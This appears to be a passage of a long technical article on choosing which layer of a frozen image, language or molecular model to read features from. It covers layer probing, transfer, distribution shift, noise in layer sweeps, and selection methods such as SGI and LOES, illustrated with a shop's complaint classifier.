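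Harun and colleagues then probed eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, three with labels and five without. The tunnel was absent from most of them and weak in both versions of ResNet-50. This result is more relevant than any CIFAR-10 result to someone who plans to download a pretrained image model.

This evidence is limited, though, because the eight test datasets are mostly pictures of animals, flowers, aircraft and everyday objects, which are fairly close to ImageNet. On tasks unlike ImageNet, Evci and colleagues' last-layer probe fell behind fine-tuning, and in a set of 15 vision models the gain from intermediate layers grew with the difficulty of the transfer. Harun and colleagues also averaged each layer's features over the height and width of the image, which can discard spatial detail from the intermediate layers and make them look less useful than they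 are.

Their work also casts doubt on the idea that the later layers do nothing specific to the task. They repeated the two-stage experiment with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, using 50 classes in each stage. At low resolution, the new classifier for the first 50 classes scored 45.6% on the extractor alone and 51.4% with the tunnel from the first stage. The tunnel raised accuracy by a similar amount at high resolution, whereas in VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 it had lowered accuracy by 18 points.

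### Training settings that hurt the last layer

Small choices in training can change how useful the last layer is for other tasks, even when the images and classes stay the same. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) compared 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other image datasets, which had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. When they trained all the networks the same way, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of last-layer probes. Among models that other groups had released, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

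They traced the difference to four settings in the standard recipe for Inception networks:

- label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty
- dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training
- an auxiliary classifier attached to an intermediate layer
- a normalisation step without its usual scale parameter

These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the regularisers among them tended to improve it slightly. But their combined effect on last-layer probes was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks.

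The example of cats and dogs suggests why label smoothing might do this. With ordinary labels, raising the score for the right class always lowers the loss, but with smoothed labels the loss rises again once the score passes an optimum. This pulls images of the same class towards the same scores, which tends to reduce the differences between them. Kornblith and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they probed only the last layer, so we don't know from their experiment whether intermediate layers were also damaged. They found that the settings mattered much less after fine-tuning, so the pretrained weights were evidently a good starting point even when a linear probe on the last layer did badly.

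### Intermediate layers under distribution shift

In all these transfer experiments, the new task had different classes. A network can also narrow too far for its own task, because any feature that predicts the training labels lowers the loss, even one that is unreliable on other data. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most water birds in the training images appear in front of water, so a network can lower its loss by recognising the background.

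Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze networks trained on data with such shortcuts and fitted a linear probe to each layer. In one of two setups, they trained the probes on the network's original training set, with no examples from the shifted data. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any subgroup, such as blond men in the celebrity-photograph dataset CelebA. Using the selected intermediate layer instead of the last raised it from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA, a variant with several shortcuts at once.

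Uselis and Oh call this setting zero-shot, but they used labelled examples from the shifted data to choose the layer. Accuracy on the original distribution generally rose with depth, so someone who compared layers only on familiar data would usually have picked the last layer or one near it. An overseer with no recorded case of a model lying would also have only familiar data for comparing layers.

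In the other setting, Uselis and Oh trained the probe on a small amount of shifted data. With at most 3% of the available labels, the gains over the last layer were 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. They give the number of training labels only as a percentage, and they used the remaining labels, at least 97%, to choose the layer and the training settings. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a user with so few labels in total could achieve.

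With all the labels, the gains shrank to 0.1, 1.1 and 3.2 points. On Waterbirds, the last layer had evidently kept the information, and using it only required more labels. The name-finding experiment with 512 examples in the previous section lacked this comparison.

On CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images, the gap did not close in the same way. The probes on ResNet-18 were trained on about 5,000 of the 10,000 labeled images for each type of damage. Accuracy was 75.3% at layer 6 of 8 and 69.9% at layer 8. Layer 6 produces eight times as many numbers per image as layer 8, but it still led by almost five points after Uselis and Oh reduced both to 512 numbers. Adding a hidden layer of 512 units to the probe raised accuracy at layer 8 by less than a point. So neither the size of the vector nor the simplicity of the probe explains much of the gap.

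As a possible cause, Uselis and Oh measured how far each layer moves new examples away from the training examples of the same group:

sensitivity = | 1 − (mean squared distance from training to test examples) / (mean squared distance among training examples) |

For small groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity was highest at the last layer. They suggest that the network may have memorised its few training examples from these groups. This would fit with the finding that collapse fails on test images, since a network can move a memorised training photograph to its class mean without doing the same for a new one. The link between sensitivity and accuracy remains a correlation, because they did not change a layer's sensitivity to test whether accuracy also changed.

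The gains were much smaller for networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset. They averaged about 2 points on silhouettes and on images with conflicting shape and texture, 0.9 on ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs, and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. Even these figures are for the best layer in hindsight, because Uselis and Oh chose the layer for these networks using the test images. Vision transformers also gained less than ResNets in the tests on smaller datasets.

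### From image classifiers to language models

The large losses in the tunnel experiments come from networks trained on small images with few classes, and they mostly disappeared in the ImageNet-pretrained models that Harun and colleagues tested. Rules such as "probe at 40% depth" also don't transfer between networks, because the boundary moved from 37% to 85% of depth even between networks trained on CIFAR data.

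Harun and colleagues propose that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, until no tunnel remains. They tested only image models and list other kinds of data as future work. If the same held for language models, training on web text, with its many possible next tokens, should leave little or no tunnel. But a language model's last layer could still narrow, because its vector is used only to predict the next token. The small decline that *Where meaning lives* measured in decoder models fits this explanation but does not show that the next-token objective caused it.

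## Which layers give the best features in frozen models

Researchers first compared the layers of language models to locate linguistic features. In 2019, Liu, Gardner and colleagues probed intermediate layers for the linguistic knowledge they capture. Odonnat and colleagues summarise a paper from the same year by Tenney, Das and Pavlick as finding that BERT, an encoder model, represents the steps of the traditional language-processing pipeline in identifiable places. That pipeline runs from parts of speech through sentence structure to meaning. If different layers specialise in different steps, the best layer depends on what the user wants to predict.

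Later work measures how useful each layer is for practical tasks, and its estimates of what an intermediate layer gains vary widely.

### Text embeddings from every layer

An embedding is one vector that stands for a whole text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten are classification tasks. The other 22 mostly use distances or angles between embeddings directly to group texts into clusters, rank candidate texts, decide whether two texts match, or compare the similarity of two sentences with human ratings.

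The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent update. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

These figures are for the best layer, picked after seeing the results, so the number of tasks on which an earlier layer beat the last one is weak evidence. In a network with 24 equally good layers, an earlier layer would score highest by chance 23 times out of 24. The size of the gain is better evidence, since an average improvement of 16% across many tasks is unlikely to be luck.

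### Nine language models at 60% depth

Odonnat and colleagues ran over 144,000 probes, about 54,000 of them on language models. They used nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. At each of the eight points in every block, they averaged the token vectors and trained a linear probe on 8 to 16 labelled examples per class, repeating this ten times. A two-class task like the shop's would use 16 to 32 labelled messages.

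The table gives each model's average accuracy using the last layer's residual stream, then the change in percentage points from using other layers or modules. The final column uses the best layer and module, chosen in hindsight.

| Model | Last layer, residual stream | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
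| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

In these models, the choice of module mattered more than the exact layer. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth gained only about 0.5 points on average, while reading the output of the second normalisation step at that depth gained 2.4. Even the best residual-stream layer, chosen in hindsight, gained a little over one point, or 39% of the gain in the final column.

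Odonnat and colleagues chose the module and the depth after seeing these results. The best depth for the second normalisation was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with an average of 60%. The 2.4-point gain was therefore measured on the same models and tasks that suggested the rule, and it may be smaller on others. In a 36-layer model, 60% depth is the 22nd layer. But all nine models are dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights, unlike in gpt-oss-120b. The shop would have to test the rule on its own model.

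The results also differed by kind of task. Eight of the 24 tasks concern sentiment or emotion, for instance in Polish and Bulgarian reviews. On each of these eight, the residual stream at 60% depth beat the last layer by 2.0 to 8.9 points, averaged over the nine models. On the ten tasks about topics, mostly of news articles, the change ranged from −4.7 to +0.6 points. The tasks were grouped after the results were known, and they also differ in language and length, so this is only tentative evidence that the kind of task matters. It does suggest that the shop, whose complaints resemble negative reviews, could gain more from an intermediate layer than the overall average implies.

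A better reading point can make a general-purpose model perform about as well as some dedicated embedding models, but not as well as the best. Gemma 3 12B reached 64.2% with the fixed rule, close to the 64.4% of EmbeddingGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3 to produce embeddings. Gemini Embedding, a larger commercial system, reached 71.6%.

### Why the reported gains differ

The two papers' figures, "up to 16%" and "about half a point", are less contradictory than they seem. The first is the top of a range that starts at 2%, and it uses the best layer chosen in hindsight. The second is an average over nine models at one fixed depth. Some individual gains in Odonnat and colleagues' data are also large. On the Polish reviews, for example, Qwen3 8B went from 43.0% at the last layer to 58.5% at the second normalisation at 60% depth.

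The tasks differ too. All of Odonnat and colleagues' tasks train a probe, whereas most of Skean and colleagues' tasks compare embeddings directly. Suppose the last layer gives a complaint the vector (10, 1) and an ordinary message the vector (10, −1), where the first entry is the same for every message. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, a standard measure of closeness, is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

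so a clustering method would treat the messages as almost identical. If an intermediate layer gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the cosine similarity is 0 and the messages are easy to separate. A linear probe can do the task at either layer, because it can learn to ignore the first entry. Moving to the intermediate layer would therefore help the clustering method a great deal and the probe hardly at all.

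This could plausibly explain the larger gains in *Layer by Layer*, though comparing the gains on its ten classification tasks with those on the other 22 would test this more directly.

Differences between the models are harder to assess. Skean and colleagues' detailed comparisons use small models, such as the 410-million-parameter Pythia. But Odonnat and colleagues' hindsight gains increased with model size within Qwen3 and Llama 3, so small size does not obviously explain larger gains. The models also differ in age and training data, and neither paper isolates those factors.

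### What normalisation changes

All nine language models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm. For a token vector h with d entries, entry i of the output is

Norm(h)_i = g_i h_i / √((1/d) Σ_j h_j²)

Dividing by the denominator removes the vector's overall length, and the learned factor g_i then rescales each entry. The output depends only on h, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information. Any advantage for a single token must therefore come from making the information in h easier to access.

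One example is Llama 3 1B on a task that sorts news by topic in Siswati, a language of southern Africa. At 60% depth, a probe on the residual stream scored 51.6%, while a probe on the second normalisation output scored 74.4%. A probe on the last layer's residual stream scored 70.8%. These figures are noisy because the task has only 80 texts. The token vectors at 60% depth do contain information about the topic, since the model computes its last layer from them, but someone who had probed only the residual stream could have missed it.

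Normalisation could improve access in at least two ways, the first of which involves the readout. One very long vector can dominate a plain average, as the marker token's does in Llama-3.1-8B. If the model normalises each vector before averaging, and the learned factors are equal, every token has equal weight. The average can then be much more informative than that of the original vectors, even though no token has gained any information.

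The second way involves the probe's training. The factors g_i can enlarge a small but useful entry. This matters because Odonnat and colleagues penalised the probes' squared weights, and a small entry needs a large weight to have much effect. The protocol they describe for language models also does not rescale each feature to unit variance. For image models they did rescale the features, and the second normalisation was the best module in only 9.3% of cases.

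Part of the gain might therefore disappear if the user rescaled the residual-stream features or normalised each token's vector before averaging, both of which are easy to try. A direct test would compare the output of the second normalisation with its input, the stream just after the attention module's addition. The table's comparison at 60% depth instead uses the stream after the feedforward module has also added its output, so the two sets of features differ in both normalisation and the feedforward module's contribution.

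Still, the advantage of normalised vectors is too consistent to be chance. The second normalisation was the best of the eight modules in eight of the nine models. In the ninth, Gemma 3 4B, the best was the first linear map of the feedforward module, whose input is the normalised vector.

### Feedforward activations in image models

For images, Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 models from four families, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. ViT models learn from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, and AIMv2 models learn by generating image patches and text in sequence. The 18 datasets had between 1,020 and 138,000 training images, so the image probes had far more labels than the language probes.

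The best module was usually the feedforward activation, which is the vector between the feedforward module's nonlinear function and its second linear map. It gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for the residual stream. If all eight modules were equally good, each would be best in about 12.5% of combinations. The best depth varied, but it was most often the last layer, so Odonnat and colleagues proposed the last layer's feedforward activation as a fixed choice.

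This choice beat the last layer's residual stream in 63.7% of combinations. Among the four models with 307 million parameters, the average gains were 2.3 points for ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3.

However, four of the 15 models lost accuracy on average. The loss was 6.6 points for ViT-B, the smallest supervised model, and between 0.3 and 1.0 points for three of the four DINOv3 models. Averaged over all 15 models, the rule gained only about 0.3 points, compared with about 2.2 for the best location in hindsight. Odonnat and colleagues report that the rule recovers 41.9% of the hindsight gain, but that average must underweight losses, because ViT-B's losses alone would otherwise pull it lower. In ViT-B, feedforward activations from intermediate layers often beat the standard choice, so the rule failed there because of the layer depth it specifies.

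The activation might also do better just because it is wider. In the ViT with 307 million parameters, it has 4,096 entries and the residual stream has 1,024, so a probe on the activation gets four times as many features.

Odonnat and colleagues checked this by probing the output of the first linear map in the feedforward module, which is just as wide as the activation. They did so for the four models with 307 million parameters:

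| Model family | Residual stream | First linear map | Feedforward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The wider vector from the linear map did worse than the residual stream in all four, so extra entries do not help by themselves. But this control is only partial, because each of the vector's 4,096 numbers is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the normalised vector, so a linear probe cannot use them to express any new rule. The nonlinear function makes new rules possible, and a greater width allows more of them. A stricter control would compress the activation to 1,024 numbers before probing it, much as Uselis and Oh equalised the widths of their layers.

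The nonlinear function may also keep the averaging from cancelling out features. Suppose a feature is +1 in one image patch and −1 in another. Its average is 0, the same as in an image where it is 0 in both patches. If the function first replaces negative values with zero, the averages become 0.5 and 0, and a linear probe can tell the images apart. Like normalisation, this makes existing information easier for a simple probe to use.

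### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Odonnat and colleagues also found that a better reading point tended to help more on harder datasets. They defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the error of a standard last-layer probe, averaged over all the models. Across the 18 datasets, transfer difficulty and hindsight gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

Some of this correlation arises because gains are measured in percentage points. A probe that already gets 99.6% of flower photographs right can gain at most 0.4 points, while a probe that gets 5% right can gain up to 95. The best reading point doesn't reliably remove a larger share of the errors on harder datasets. For the four models with 307 million parameters, it removed roughly 8% to 24% of the errors on CIFAR-10, but only 3% to 6% on RxRx1, a dataset of cell images and the hardest of the 18.

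Two further experiments give better evidence about depth. In one, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on increasingly damaged images from CIFAR-10C. As the damage got worse, the best layer moved earlier. More room for improvement would not by itself cause that shift.

In the other experiment, they probed ViT-B before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers were best on the datasets least like the pretraining images. Afterwards, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. Fine-tuning removed the drop in the later layers, so the drop was not a fixed property of the architecture. This fits the explanation that later layers specialise in whatever the network was last trained to do.

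Gains were smaller in model families that processed more data during pretraining. Reading features from the best point in the network removed 15.7% of errors for ViT but 7.6% for DINOv3, which had processed about 15 times as many image tokens. Odonnat and colleagues call this finding observational because it rests on only four families, which also differ in training objective and data quality.

### Models whose last layer is best

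Skean and colleagues reached a different conclusion about image models. On ImageNet, accuracy rose through the last layer in ViT, DINOv2 and two models that learn by reconstructing hidden patches. Only AIM, the predecessor of AIMv2, peaked at an intermediate layer. AIM learns by predicting the next patch, much as a language model predicts the next token, so they attribute the peak to this autoregressive training.

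In *Perception Encoder: The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) dispute the general rule. Odonnat and colleagues report that Bolya's team found the best embeddings at intermediate layers of models with contrastive training, which is not autoregressive. Uselis and Oh also found that intermediate layers work better under distribution shift in some vision transformers.

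Much of this conflict probably comes from the choice of test images. ImageNet contains photographs like those many image models train on, and a supervised ViT may have trained on the same classes. The last layer should do well on such data, as it did in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50. Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layer also did well on familiar datasets, but that intermediate layers did better on unfamiliar ones, such as Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings. This was true even of DINOv3, whose developers had reported that classification accuracy rises smoothly towards the final layers.

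Autoregressive training may still contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers beat the last one in BERT, which is not autoregressive. In Odonnat and colleagues' data, the autoregressive AIMv2 models had average hindsight gains of 1.5 to 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 to 4.3 for the supervised ViT models. Those gains include the choice of module, so they don't isolate the effect of depth, but they provide no evidence that autoregressive image models benefit most.

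The final layers of a language model can also give the best features. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, probed three versions of GPT-2 for whether an input was about sentiment, arithmetic or a factual question. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in the standard version and approached 90% in the final layers of GPT-2 Medium. They describe DistilGPT-2 as peaking in the middle, but they place the peak around layers 5 and 6, which are the last two of its six layers.

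This is weak evidence about useful features because the three kinds of input were synthetic and differed in obvious ways, such as whether they contained numbers. The results also seem sensitive to the set-up, since in another experiment in the same paper, a last-layer probe for the same three categories averaged only 73% on GPT-2 Medium.

### Molecules and proteins

*Unlocking Chemical Insights* (Pinto, 2025) compares layers outside text and images, in models of molecules. Pinto took frozen features from every layer of five models and used them for 22 tasks in drug development, such as predicting toxicity or how well the gut absorbs a compound. The datasets had between 475 and 13,130 compounds. Instead of a linear probe, Pinto used TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes nonlinear predictions from a table of labelled examples.

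An intermediate layer beat the last one in 81% of the 110 combinations of model and task. The average improvement was 5.4% and the largest was 28.6%. No single depth was best across models and tasks.

Pinto chose each layer by its test score, so the 81% is not evidence that intermediate layers are better. The five models have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If all the layers in each model were equally good, a layer before the last would still score highest about 84% of the time. Choosing by test score can also inflate the average improvement, especially when the test set is small or the model has many layers. The two deepest models showed the largest gains, 7.9% and 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for the shallowest. Either selection or real differences between layers could explain this pattern, and Pinto's comparison cannot distinguish between them.

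*Pretrained protein language model transfer learning* compared middle and later layers of transformers and convolutional networks of several sizes, and found that middle layers can be as effective as later ones for predicting protein properties. Using a middle layer saves computation even when it performs no better, because the user doesn't need to run the layers after it.

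## Choosing a layer with few labels or none

The best depth has varied with the model, the task and the module, so the shop cannot look up which layer to use. The standard solution is a sweep, in which the shop splits its labelled messages into training and validation sets, trains one probe per layer on the training set, and keeps the layer whose probe scores highest on the validation set. This takes little extra computation, but the scores are noisy when labels are scarce.

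### Noise in a layer sweep

Suppose that a model has 32 layers, that a probe on any of them would get 80% of new messages right, and that the shop validates on 100 messages. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average about 2.07 standard errors above the true value. The winning layer would therefore score about 88%, which is 8 points too high, although it is no better than the others. Searching all 288 reading points of a 36-layer model would raise the excess only to about 11 points, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates.

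Real errors are not independent, since the shop scores every probe on the same 100 messages. If some of them are sarcastic and every probe misses those, all the scores drop together, which can't change which layer wins. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the winner's expected excess in points is about

2.07 × 4 × √(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.75, one layer is right and the other wrong on about 8 of the 100 messages, and the excess is still 4.1 points, which is larger than many real gains. Across the nine language models Odonnat and colleagues studied, even the best residual-stream layer, chosen in hindsight, gained only a little over one point on average.

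Suppose that one layer really reaches 83% while the other 31 stay at 80%. With the same correlation, the sweep picks the better layer only about 31% of the time, so the shop can expect to gain just under one point, but the chosen layer's validation score will typically suggest a gain of more than four points.

Cross-validation uses every labeled message for both training and validation. The shop divides all 300 messages into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored once. The standard error falls to 2.3 points, and the winner's excess, again at ρ = 0.75, falls to 2.4 points. The winning score is still too high, so an unbiased estimate of accuracy requires test messages that were not used to choose the layer.

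### A fixed depth depends on the readout

A user who fixes the layer in advance avoids this noise and can use every label for the probe. One option is to use the layer 60% of the way through the model, but the best depth also depends on how the user combines the token vectors.

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained linear and small nonlinear probes on every layer of 25 text models with 66 to 581 million parameters, producing 617 curves of score against depth across 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs that used averaged token vectors, and in the last third in 66.8% of runs that used the vector of the CLS summary token.

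The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the runs with averaged tokens were all classification tasks, while the CLS runs also included multiple-choice questions and comparisons of two sentences. But the difference is still large within classification, where some layer in the first third came within one point of the best layer in 83.2% of averaged runs and 20.6% of CLS runs. Batra and colleagues suggest that averaging lets a probe use evidence from individual words in early layers, whereas the CLS vector contains that evidence only after attention has moved it there. With averaging, the best layer also beat the best CLS layer in 96.3% of matched classification runs, by 8.3 points on average.

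This doesn't mean the shop should read an early layer of gpt-oss-120b. That model is a decoder, and Batra and colleagues tested their four decoder models only on multiple-choice questions.

### Effective rank and matrix-based entropy

Other label-free methods adapt the choice to the model by measuring the geometry of its vectors. The shop could run thousands of unlabelled messages through the model and stack one vector per message from a given layer into a matrix H. The singular values of H, written σ_1, σ_2 and so on from largest to smallest, measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Effective rank summarises how evenly they are spread:

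π_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp( −Σ_i π_i log π_i )

If the singular values are (1, 1, 1, 1), every share π_i is 1/4 and the effective rank is 4. If they are (10, 1, 1, 1), the largest share is 77% and the effective rank is 2.2, although the vectors still extend in four directions.

Skean and colleagues use a related quantity, matrix-based entropy. It starts from the eigenvalues λ_i of H Hᵀ, which are the squares of the singular values:

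S_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ_i (λ_i / Σ_j λ_j)^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ p_i log p_i with p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so for (10, 1, 1, 1) the exponential of S_1 is only 1.2. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank is never larger than this exponential. With the definition of effective rank given here, the inequality is reversed. In this example, effective rank is 2.2 and the exponential is 1.2.

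A broad spectrum of singular values can help a penalised probe. The probe needs a large weight to use a direction with a small singular value, such as the shrunken feature b in the earlier example, and the penalty discourages large weights.

But neither formula includes the labels. A layer with the spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1) might encode only a message's topic, length, language and time of day. In a layer with the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1), the dominant direction might separate complaints from ordinary messages perfectly. Effective rank would favour the first layer, which is useless to the shop. Adding random noise to every vector would also usually raise effective rank.

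Measurements also suggest that a broader spread of token vectors does not always mean a better layer. Pythia's best layers were often near the middle, where the entropy of the token vectors within a text dips. Skean and colleagues found strong associations in Pythia-410M between several label-free measures and the layers' task scores, but they used distance correlation, which doesn't show whether high or low values are better.

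Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, tested whether geometric measures such as effective rank indicate text quality and found no general link. Several of the measures mostly tracked text length, though effective rank did so much less. On human-written text, 88% to 97% of the variance in the measures came from which model processed the text. Comparing layers of one model on the same texts avoids much of this problem, but a raw effective rank means little outside such a comparison.

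### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues combine several measurements into the Stable Geometry Index (SGI), which gives each layer a score

G = R + C + S + P

and selects the layer with the highest total. They rescale each measurement across the layers of the model, so that a layer competes only with the others in the same network.

- R, the residual term, comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the singular values against the logarithms of their positions. It is high where the line fits poorly, meaning that the spectrum departs from a power law.
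- C, the capacity term, is Z(1 + Z), where Z is effective rank on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1.
- S, the stability term, favours a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. It also favours vectors that spread in many directions locally, which it estimates from the distances to each vector's two nearest neighbours.
- P, the depth term, is a rescaled version of d⁴(1 − d), where d is the layer's depth as a fraction of the network. It peaks at 80% depth and is zero at the last layer.

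An appendix table describes R as "low residual power-law error", which is the opposite of the formula in the main text. Anyone implementing SGI should check R against the released code.

The main test of SGI covers 12 encoders and eight datasets, fewer than the study of 25 models and 13 datasets, and yields 383 evaluations across readouts, probes and data splits. SGI gained 1.20 points over the last layer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54. Choosing the best layer in hindsight would have gained 3.00 points, so SGI recovered 40% of the possible gain without labels. It picked one of the top three layers in 51.7% of evaluations, compared with 38.9% for always using the last layer. Choosing by effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, and choosing by entropy alone lost 0.29.

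SGI has no fitted coefficients, but its designers still had to choose the square in R, the extra factor in C and the fourth power in P. Batra and colleagues compared ten variants of the formula on the same 383 evaluations and describe no separate development data. The published version scored highest, as expected if these results guided the design. Its 1.20 points may therefore be too optimistic, much like a layer's score on the validation set used to choose it.

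The depth term isn't geometric, yet removing it cut the gain from 1.20 to 0.73. The main comparison doesn't include a rule that always uses the layer at 80% depth, so it is unclear how much the geometric terms improve on a good fixed choice.

On tasks that rate how similar two sentences are, the best layers also had lower SGI scores than the last layer, by 0.41 on average, and their capacity term was lower by 0.72. Choosing a layer by SGI still beat using the last layer on these tasks across model families, but the best layers' lower scores confirm that a useful layer need not have a broad spectrum.

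Results outside the 12 encoders varied widely. The gain was 6.51 points for encoder-decoder models, which process the input with one network and generate output with another, but only 0.11 for decoder-only models. Batra and colleagues also tried four larger models:

| Model | Gain over the last layer |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | +5.11 points |
| Mamba-2.8B | +4.96 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | +2.78 points |
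| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.89 points |

These models were not in the original set, so they are a better test of the formula, although the datasets were not new. Only six of the 57 evaluations used Qwen3.5-4B, the model most like the shop's, and in those SGI recovered about a quarter of the gain available in hindsight. The paper also compares SGI with a learned mix of all the layers, a method covered in the next section.

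### LOES: choosing several layers with labels

A user with some labels can directly measure how well each layer predicts them and combine that measure with the layer's geometry. Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES) does this and selects several complementary layers (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*).

LOES uses ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on squared weights. The matrix X contains the vectors from one layer, and Y has a column for each class, with a 1 where an example belongs to that class and a 0 elsewhere. The weights that minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² are

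W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

A computer can calculate them directly, without the repeated training steps of a logistic probe. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a ridge regression to each layer and choose the layer with the best combination of low error and an even spectrum.
2. Subtract the predictions from Y to get the residual, the part of the labels still unexplained.
3. From each remaining layer, remove whatever a linear map can already predict from the chosen layers. Fit what is left to the residual.
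4. Add a penalty for an uneven spectrum and one for overlap with the chosen layers. In classification, give credit to layers whose class averages lie far from a single line. Choose the layer with the lowest total.
5. Fit the new layer's original vectors to Y, add the predictions to the running total, and return to step 2 until there are three or four layers.

The user then joins the chosen layers' vectors and trains a classifier on them.

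Step 5 fits the full labels again instead of the residual, so from the third layer on, the residual no longer measures what a joint probe would get wrong. For example, if the first two layers each predict 0.8 for a complaint whose label is 1, their sum is 1.6 and the residual is −0.6, although both layers were nearly right. Batra and colleagues say they refit deliberately because the final probe also uses the original vectors.

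Even so, LOES performed well in tests of six frozen image models on seven datasets, with five random seeds each. Three layers chosen by LOES significantly beat the last layer in 37 of the 42 combinations and did significantly worse in two, by about 0.2 points. Both losses occurred with DeiT, a model pretrained on ImageNet, on datasets drawn from ImageNet.

The comparisons with simpler choices are more informative about the selection itself. Batra and colleagues ran them on ModernBERT, a 22-layer encoder. The two tasks sort requests to a voice assistant by subject:

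| Layers used | MTOP | MASSIVE Scenario | Time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 78.1% | 62.8% | none |
| Last four | 79.2% | 63.4% | none |
| Four random layers | 93.9% | 77.5% | none |
| Best four in a layer sweep | 94.6% | 78.8% | 840 seconds |
| Four chosen by LOES | 94.5% | 78.5% | 5 seconds |

Four randomly chosen layers achieved more than 90% of LOES's gain on both tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from using layers other than the last few, and choosing carefully among those layers added little. Random choice is riskier, though. With three randomly chosen layers, accuracy on MASSIVE Scenario was only 66.8%. The sweep, which trained each layer's probe for five passes through the data, matched LOES in accuracy but took 160 times as long.

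A single well-chosen layer can provide much of the benefit of using several. In a separate MTOP experiment, the last layer scored 81.4%, a single layer chosen by LOES scored 92.5%, and four layers scored 95.8%.

Batra and colleagues also trained classifiers on all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base. On MTOP, the best set scored 97.8%, LOES 96.7% and the last layer 95.5%. LOES thus achieved about half of the best set's gain over the last layer. On a dataset of emotions, it achieved 37%. These fractions are probably underestimates, because picking the highest of 220 noisy test scores tends to overstate how good the best set is.

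LOES normally uses 20% of the training data to choose layers, but can work with much less. On MTOP, accuracy was 95.90% when it chose layers with 64 labels and 95.96% with 512. Without the geometric terms, accuracy was lower but almost as stable, at 90.6% with 64 labels and 90.9% with 512. Adding the spectrum penalty alone raised the 64-label figure to 95.9%. However, LOES used the 64 labels only to choose layers. The final classifier trained on the much larger training set, so the result doesn't show that 64 labels in total would be enough for high accuracy.

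### Working with 20, 200 or 2,000 labels

Neither paper compares methods at fixed total numbers of labels, so the following suggestions are inferences from their results and from the sampling errors. They assume a two-class task like the shop's, accuracy near 80% and ρ = 0.75.

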